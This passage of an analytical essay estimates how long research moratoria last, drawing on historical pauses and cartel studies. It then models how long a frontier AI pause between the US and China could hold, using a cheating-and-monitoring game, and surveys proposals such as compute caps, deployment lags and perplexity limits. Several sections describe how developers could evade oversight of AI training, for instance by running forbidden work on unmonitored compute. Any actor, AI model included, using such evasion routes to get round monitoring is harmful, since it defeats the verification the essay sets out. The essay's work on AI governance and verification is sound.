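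All the voluntary pauses on the list that ended did so within three years. Longer pauses may continue because people have come to see them as normal, or because few people want to do what they forbid. But with only three ongoing cases, the pattern could also be chance.

### Funding pauses and company pauses

The three finished funding pauses have a median length of 1,767 days, or nearly five years. The ongoing suspension of pathogen research does not change this median because, at 516 days, it is still shorter than any of them. The estimated share of pauses still in force falls from 2/3 to 1/3, then reaches zero at 2,769 days only because the longest funding pause in the group has ended.

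The finished training pauses have a median of two weeks. Anthropic's ongoing pretraining delay could change that, depending on when in November it began. If the delay was already more than two weeks old in early December, an estimated 3/4 of pauses last longer than OpenAI's September pause and 2/4 last longer than its summer pause. The median then rises to the length of Anthropic's summer pause, which was several weeks. If the delay was less than six days old, it drops out of the estimate and the median remains two weeks.

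Anthropic's summer pause ended in stages. Axios reported on 1 September that most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring. Under the rule that a pause ends at the first open resumption, this one had ended by that date.

### How much one case matters

Several of the voluntary pauses could reasonably be left out. The Soviet Union acted alone in March 1958 and in 1985, much as a single company does. The American test halt began with a law that the president disliked. The creation of the gene-edited twins could count as the end of the 2015 pause rather than a violation of it.

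| Change to the list of voluntary pauses | Median | Share left after the last ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,033 days | 0.375 |
| Leave out the American test halt | 569 days | 0.29 |
| Leave out the American test halt and cloning | 569 days | 0.17 |
| Leave out both one-sided Soviet halts | More than 1,033 days, cannot be calculated | 0.5 |
| Count the twins as an ending | 1,033 days | 0.25 |
| Count the cloning pause only from 2013, when the technique arrived | 1,033 days | 0.375 |

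The median length can't be calculated if two short pauses are left out, and it falls by nearly half if one long pause is left out. Dating the start of the cloning pause 16 years later doesn't change the median, because that pause would still be 13 years long, longer than any pause that has ended.

The estimate for funding pauses is just as fragile. Adding the 1980–1993 halt in federal funding of IVF research raises the median of the survival estimate from 1,767 to 2,769 days. The halt is in the comparison group because Congress made it a legal prohibition in 1985, but someone else could reasonably count it as a funding pause.

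### Scoring the suspected causes

Eleven pauses in the first three groups have ended. The table counts the main cause of each.

| Suspected cause | Voluntary (5) | Funding (3) | One company (3) | A case it fails to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 3 | 0 | 0 | The US did not resume nuclear tests when other countries tested |
| New evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | Advisers found little sign of harm from dumping radioactive waste, and governments banned it |
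| Change of the people in charge | 0 | 2 | 0 | The American test halt has outlasted several presidents |
| Completed rules | 2 | 1 | 3 | The advice on fetal tissue was ready four years before the pause ended |

Completed rules explain the most endings, but half of those come from two companies that wrote the rules themselves. Without the company pauses, rules and competition explain three endings each. The reasoning may also be circular, because if a pause is supposed to last until there are rules, finishing the rules will look like the cause even when people finished them because they were impatient.

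To end a pause, rules also have to solve the problem that led to it. Guttinger, who studies the life sciences at the University of Exeter, argues that Asilomar succeeded because of a two-step strategy for containing the risks, and that this strategy cannot be transferred to human genome editing. Once a child is born, a laboratory cannot contain an inherited change the way it can contain bacteria. This may help explain why years of increasingly detailed criteria have not ended the 2015 pause.

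Competition explains fewer endings than rules do, but it was the main cause of all six lapses and defections in the full table, from the fission papers of 1939 to Anthropic's promise. This finding rests partly on the participants' own accounts, and blaming a rival is a convenient excuse for anyone who wants to resume. In most of these cases, however, the rival had already published, tested or released something.

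A change of president ended two of the three finished funding pauses. In both cases, the rules came after the decision to end the pause. For example, the NIH guidelines on stem cells came out in July 2009, four months after Obama's order (Herzog and Parson). No voluntary pause or company training pause ended because of a change of leader.

The count of zero for pauses ended by new evidence may be too low. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, so evidence probably mattered more in that case than in the two-week pause. Eleven cases are also too few to rule out new evidence as a cause. If it ended one pause in five, the chance of seeing none in 11 would be 0.8^11, or about 9 per cent.

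Still, evidence often settles less than people expect. In 1983 the countries in a treaty on ocean dumping adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste, pending an expert study. According to Herzog and Parson, the study reached no conclusion about low-level waste in 1985, and the countries extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed a new panel. Over six years the panel found no evidence of significant harm, but it also stressed the importance of protecting the sea, so both sides could quote it. By then most governments had turned against dumping, and in 1993 they banned it.

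### Why the reason for a pause matters

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. In a risk-management moratorium, people stop because they do not understand a danger well enough to control it. In a principled-conflict moratorium, some opponents think the activity is wrong no matter how safely it is done. In a bargaining moratorium, parties with fairly clear interests hold back while they negotiate.

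Among the 11 finished pauses, each of these types matches exactly one cause of ending. Completed rules ended the pauses over recombinant DNA, dangerous viruses and AI training, which all began because of a risk. A new president ended the two restrictions that began because of a moral conflict over embryos and abortion. Competition ended the three nuclear test moratoria, which were about bargaining.

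This makes sense, since safety rules can address a worry about accidents but not a belief that the research is wrong. But the 11 pauses are closer to a few clusters than to 11 independent cases, which makes the match weaker evidence than it looks. All three bargaining cases involve nuclear tests, and both moral conflicts took place in the US.

Bargaining moratoria outside the nuclear field have ended differently. In 2000 the US and Mexico agreed not to drill for oil for ten years in a strip along their new sea border, because Mexico feared that American companies would drain shared reservoirs. They later extended the moratorium to 2014, and it ended when another treaty set up a system for sharing the oil. American companies had wanted to drill, but the moratorium helped the US government get a border treaty that allowed drilling elsewhere in the area.

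The clusters also make it impossible to say why the groups differ in length. The training pauses are the shortest, but they all happened in 2026, in one industry, at companies that could approve their own safeguards, and any of these facts could explain the difference. Even if the five finished voluntary pauses were a random sample, finding competition as a cause in three of them would be consistent with a true share of about 15 to 95 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval).

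### Catalogues of technologies that nobody built

Larger collections of cases are of limited help because most of their entries are not pauses. Matthijs Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned for many reasons. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's rulers banned firearms for 250 years. High costs or rivalry between officials stopped other projects. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

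The catalogue shows that people sometimes do not pursue a promising technology, but it cannot show how long a deliberate pause lasts. Maas also names features that seem to have made restraint easier for a single country or organisation, including a long development period without profitable uses, control by one institution and public dislike of the technology.

AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test, looking for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but resisted because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many plausible examples, but the group had investigated only three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

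AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be a powerful restraint, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. The group's biggest doubt is whether anyone really resisted a temptation. For example, society might gain trillions from a cooler climate, but no company could collect most of that money.

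Geoengineering also suggests a cause of ending that is missing from the scores, the influence of a single respected scientist. For decades many scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo. Herzog and Parson report that a 2006 article by the atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen is credited with reopening the debate. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years of the taboo's end. If one scientist can have that much influence, an informal norm may depend heavily on a few people, even when none of them is formally in charge.

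### What business cartels add

Cartels offer a much larger sample of restraint among rivals than research pauses do. In a cartel, competing companies agree to limit production or keep prices high, although each can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years. Slightly under a tenth lasted two years or less, and a third of those that survived five years also survived ten.

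*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), an earlier survey, found that many cartels collapse within a year while others last for decades. It also gives an example of how leaving out unfinished cases can lower the average duration. The Second World War cut off many of the 71 cartels in one sample. The full sample lasted 8.3 years on average, but the 28 cartels that ended before the war averaged 3.7.

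The survey gives a simple condition for a cartel to hold. Suppose *n* equal companies share a profit of 1 each year. A company that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which the cartel collapses and it earns nothing extra. If the company values next year's profit at a fraction *δ* of this year's, keeping to the agreement is worth:

(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + ...) = 1 / [n(1 − δ)]

This is at least 1, the gain from cheating, when *δ* is at least 1 − 1/n. Companies in a cartel of two must value next year's profit at half of this year's or more, and those in a cartel of ten at nine tenths or more, so a larger cartel needs more patient members.

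Cheating nevertheless ended only three of 50 cartel episodes that Levenstein and Suslow examined across 19 industries. Competition from new companies ended just over a third, and disputes over the terms ended about a quarter. Successful cartels usually invested in ways to monitor their members. In the 2010 study, cartels were less likely to break up if they compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, although retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel already failing.

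Financial pressure may matter too. In the 2010 sample, members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, but changes in market interest rates had no clear effect. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) found that, across more than 500 American cases, cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high.

Cartels most resemble research pauses in their vulnerability to outsiders and their need for monitoring. A company that never joined a cartel can take its customers, just as a laboratory that never joined a pause can take the lead. Members of both need to know whether the others are keeping their word. But cartel members profit from holding back, while participants in a pause usually lose money or credit and mostly protect other people. Governments have also often supported research pauses, whereas antitrust action ended almost 80 per cent of the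 81 cartels. The cartels' seven-year median therefore doesn't predict how long a pause will last. It is probably too high even for cartels, because prosecutors may never notice very short ones.

The method transfers better than the number. To estimate the risk that a cartel collapses by itself, Levenstein and Suslow treat those that the authorities broke up as unfinished cases. One can treat the recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses in the same way, because rules ended them before competition did. Only the three nuclear test moratoria then count as endings, when eight, five and four cases were still running:

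7/8 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.525

If only competition could end a voluntary pause, about 52 per cent of pauses would last longer than 1,033 days, instead of 37.5 per cent. This estimate assumes that biologists faced the same pressure to resume as nuclear powers, which they probably did not.

Cartels also seem to improve with practice. Swedish brewers failed to agree for about a decade, formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and in 1906 formed another that lasted 50 years. Two of the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed found that experienced cartels generally lasted longer. The nuclear powers had also been through several failed moratoria when the US stopped testing in 1992, though other things had changed by then too.

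## How long could a pause in frontier AI last?

If one leading AI company stopped alone, its American rivals could overtake it within a few months. If all the leading American companies stopped, Chinese developers would probably need between seven months and a year to catch up. A pause that the US and China both observed could last longer. In the main example of a November 2026 economic model, two rival countries could both prefer a monitored pause to a race until month 18.9. That date depends on guesses about what each country wants and what inspections would cost. Under other plausible guesses, no agreement is possible even at the start, or one could last until at least month 31.8.

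### What is different about AI

Far more money is at stake than in any earlier pause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, before Genentech existed. But an AI company can keep selling its existing models during a pause in training and use the spare computing power to serve more customers.

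Few companies can train frontier models, which makes a pause easier to negotiate and monitor than one among hundreds of fertility clinics. The largest training runs also need huge data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Outsiders would probably notice a new site long before it could train a model.

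It is much harder to see what the chips in an existing data centre are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants companies to report regularly how they use their computing power and to let outside auditors check the reports.

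Computing power also keeps growing while training is stopped. If it doubles every six months, a country that cheats two years into a pause has 16 times as much as it had at the beginning.

### How a follower catches up

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan builds a model around this growth, with a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The countries are generic, but Gan uses them to test the kind of agreement that others have proposed for the US and China.

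The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up because it has less left to copy.

In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the time to catch up is:

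T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here *G* is the gap, *δ* is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the monthly progress from the follower's own research. Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13 per cent of it a month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. At first the follower gains 16.4 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in about six months. But with 50 points left it gains only about 10 a month, and near the end little more than 3.4. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months rather than six.

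In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as computers multiply and as AI gets better at AI research. The catch-up time at the start is still 12 months, because Gan chose the numbers to give that result. A leader that paused alone for longer than that would lose its lead.

### Why the response window shrinks

If both countries stop improving their models and continue only their safety research, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower secretly resumes after two years, its research starts four times as fast as it would have on the first day of the pause, and it catches up in 5.74 months.

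The leading country also has that long to respond to cheating, if it can restart immediately. This time can therefore fall by half during a pause, even if the two countries look equally far apart throughout.

### Where the 6.89 months come from

A shorter window requires more monitoring, and at some point that burden outweighs the value of the agreement. To find that point, Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full strategic control. If both countries pause or both race, they expect to share control equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

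| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| You advance secretly and the rival does not react | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| You wait while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

As in the nuclear payoff table, each country would like to advance while the other holds back. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. With a probability *q* of being caught in time, cheating is worth:

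1.0q + 3.2(1 − q)

This is no more than the 2.5 from pausing if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. A one-in-three chance of getting caught would therefore deter a cheat that weighs its options this way.

While somebody is cheating, inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one discovery in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. An agreement raises that payoff by 1.5, from 1.0 to 2.5, so each country will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, the shortest window that gives a 32 per cent chance of discovery is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

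| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) | Payoff left from pausing (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay them.

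Deterrence in this model is fairly weak, since a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take a monitoring rate of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government that believed its survival was at stake might refuse to rely on such odds. Gan also notes that racing remains a stable outcome even after both countries have accepted the agreement, since neither wants to be the only one to pause. A pause might therefore fail even during the period when the model shows it could work.

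### What changes the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
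| The leader's own time to break away also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower matches the leader's computing power and does not rely on diffusion | Never works |

Equal safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a joint pause by about a third, from 10 to 6.8 per cent in the game. Pausing is then worth 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

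In the example, which assumes a 36-month pause, cooperation still holds at month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. A country that began cheating after that could not catch up before the planned restart, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day.

Most of these inputs are assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The monitoring cost, the growth of computing power and the leader's 12-month window are also assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 81 per cent share for diffusion comes from fitting the model to them. The inputs are therefore too rough to support the decimal in "18.9". The direction of the result is more reliable, because the response window must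 shrink if both sides keep adding research capacity while their models stand still.

Agreeing that AI is more dangerous does not necessarily make a pause last longer. A catastrophe risk of 40 per cent in a race is much lower than the 80 per cent in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the paper. With that scenario's risks, a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart, and a follower that knew this could cheat freely. Safety research makes the leader's threat to restart believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. But if unrestrained development carried a 25 per cent risk, the countries would gain so little by pausing that the agreement would fail at month 0.1.

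Gan also assumes that the follower wins decisively if it overtakes the leader during the pause. In one run of the model, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, which waits out the full 36-month pause. The leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. If governments cared only about finishing first, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

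### One company, one country or two

| Who pauses | What limits the pause | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Its lead over other American companies | A few months |
| All the leading American companies | Their lead over Chinese developers | 7 months at the present pace, or 12 in Gan's model |
| The US and China | The cost of detecting cheating in time | Month 18.9 in Gan's main example |

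The first two limits are the time a leader has before a rival catches up, but a worried company might resume much sooner. The third limit is about 575 days, a little over half the 1,033-day median estimated from earlier voluntary pauses.

A company could make a lone pause less risky by planning to resume if no rival follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes such a pause, in which the company would stop its frontier training runs and move the staff to safety research and products. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition with rivals. Irving admits that it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

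Estimates of how long the American companies could pause together depend on how much Chinese developers rely on them. Finke puts the US lead at about seven months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training a model on another model's answers. This is the same effect as Gan's diffusion, and it is why the model's estimate for the leader is 12 months.

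In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that the US has about nine times China's computing power for AI. Parrack thinks this is the main American advantage and that counting months misses it. As AI takes over more research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments, so the US could slow down and later speed up faster than China could. Parrack says this could go wrong if China pooled its computers in one project while American companies kept theirs apart, if export controls failed, or if the US lost its lead by accident.

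The longest pause proposed for the US and China is in Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only at audited sites. The pause would last five years, more than three times as long as a pause can be sustained in Gan's main example. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or planning an earlier restart. Limiting the growth of computing power would address the cause more directly, but Gan's model takes that growth as given.

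The length of a pause matters because safety research accumulates. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a full-speed race, 27 per cent after a 12-month joint pause and 7 per cent after a 24-month one. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced level somehow ends the danger from the other. If the other country continues, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent, so what happens after the restart can matter as much as the pause.

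### Proposals to slow down without stopping

Several people want to delay dangerous AI while development continues. The best-known proposal is Amodei's, which would make the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build stronger ones. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
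| Wait of 14 days | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 60 days | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| Capping capability research at 15 per cent of computing power | About a year | Very rapid AI-driven progress |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the estimates for superintelligence, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives those for white-collar work and the pretraining delay. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both sources use models from the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days for the effect of the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

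A waiting period adds so little because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might give safety work "an extra year or two". By these estimates, the wait would add about four months, unless the agency made it much longer.

A cap on the computing power used for research would have a larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that spends 64 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under the cap, capabilities research falls to 19 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent, while safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4 to 11 per cent. The company would have more to sell in the short run, which might make the cap easier to accept. Larsen and Dean still consider a year too short, and would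 use it to negotiate a longer international deal. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap with a deployment lag, since a cap slows research at once and a lag has more effect later.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The company could then use that model only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The hash gives the auditor a start date that the company can't secretly change. The company could keep training the model during this period, because a ban on training would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

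OpenAI prefers a limit on AI's ability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested Jakub Pachocki's idea of setting the limit by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5.

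Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies could then obey the limit while their models became steadily more dangerous. A perplexity limit might still be useful alongside others, since it would restrict one important source of progress.

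### How should an agreement end?

Negotiators usually think about what to forbid before they think about when to allow it again. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that named the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The treaties mostly set out how one country could leave early.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to limit the computing power used to train a model. Some progress would continue under such a limit because data and algorithms would still improve. An ideal condition for relaxing the limit would track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave countries some freedom to change their minds and have worked before, but no condition does well on all four counts.

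A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it can run out while AI is still dangerous. Developers can also spend its last months preparing to speed up. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. Finke considers asking the council narrower questions, such as whether anyone can prove that a system meets stated safety requirements.

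Finke proposes an agreement that begins with a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for safely resuming. A member country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly catching up. The fastest frontier data centre took roughly four months to build, so members could act before the newcomer finished one.

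This design would avoid the main weakness of the bird flu pause, whose participants began without saying how anyone would know that they had met its aims. It could still fail in a similar way if the new organisation finished late, because the members would then have to either let the limit expire without conditions or extend it without knowing for how long. They should make that choice in the original text, when none of them yet knows who would gain from a delay. The notice period also would not protect against the secret resumption in Gan's model, because a member that resumed secretly would not give notice.

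### Is a general pause impossible or necessary?

Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants to slow down during the period he considers most dangerous. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI, and that they can make it very small with the right choices. His plan includes cooperating with China on safety while keeping the best chips from it. He welcomes a new hotline through which the US and China are meant to report AI incidents to each other.

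Lifland doubts that a year or two of safety research, even with AI helping, would be enough to learn how to keep superintelligent AI under control. If the work takes many years, the American lead over China is far too short, so only an international agreement can provide the time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race whatever the US did, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

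Others doubt that slowing down is enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, but thinks Amodei simply asserts that careful engineering will make AI safe enough. Mowshowitz also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

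The two sides disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, and nobody has good evidence on that. Amodei's position depends on the research being quick. If it takes a year or two, the US might find that time without a treaty, although his waiting period alone would not provide it. If it takes ten years, the choice is between a deal with China and accepting a large risk.

Gan's example shows that a pause can benefit both countries even if each distrusts the other, so Amodei goes too far if he means that rivalry alone makes a deal impossible. But the example assumes that inspectors can detect secret AI research at an affordable price. Until governments test such inspections, nobody can say whether Amodei is right about the feasibility of a deal.

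### What could enforce a pause, or break it

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

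None of these layers requires anyone to stop or slow down. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no legal requirements, though its text allows for laws later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu writes, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Scientific American had quoted the prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down", and Musk could sign this accord without slowing down. The accord may still help a future pause, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check whether its training had stopped.

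Eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

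The suit threatens a joint pause by American companies more than a pause by a single company or one under a treaty. A company that stops alone has made no agreement with a competitor, and governments can sign treaties. Even if the subscribers lose, lawyers may advise companies not to discuss dates or limits with each other, and companies can't plan a joint pause without discussing both. A law that required every company to pause would remove the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to make an agreement with each other.

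Export controls could make an American pause last longer by slowing China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that losing access to such data centres entirely could double the time between major releases at Moonshot, a Chinese developer, to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants Congress to go further and supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

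In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months, while halving diffusion adds 2.9. If that is roughly right, protecting model weights and algorithms from theft may delay the follower more than restricting chips would, though Gan does not compare their costs.

Controls could also make China less willing to join a pause. They give the US more time to respond, but they may also convince China that it would lose a race and would get a smaller share of control under an agreement that preserves the American lead. In Gan's example, giving the leader 55 per cent of control instead of half makes secret cheating more tempting to the follower and ends cooperation eight months earlier. American negotiators might therefore have to offer China something in return, such as access to some chips under inspection or a share of the benefits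 of AI.
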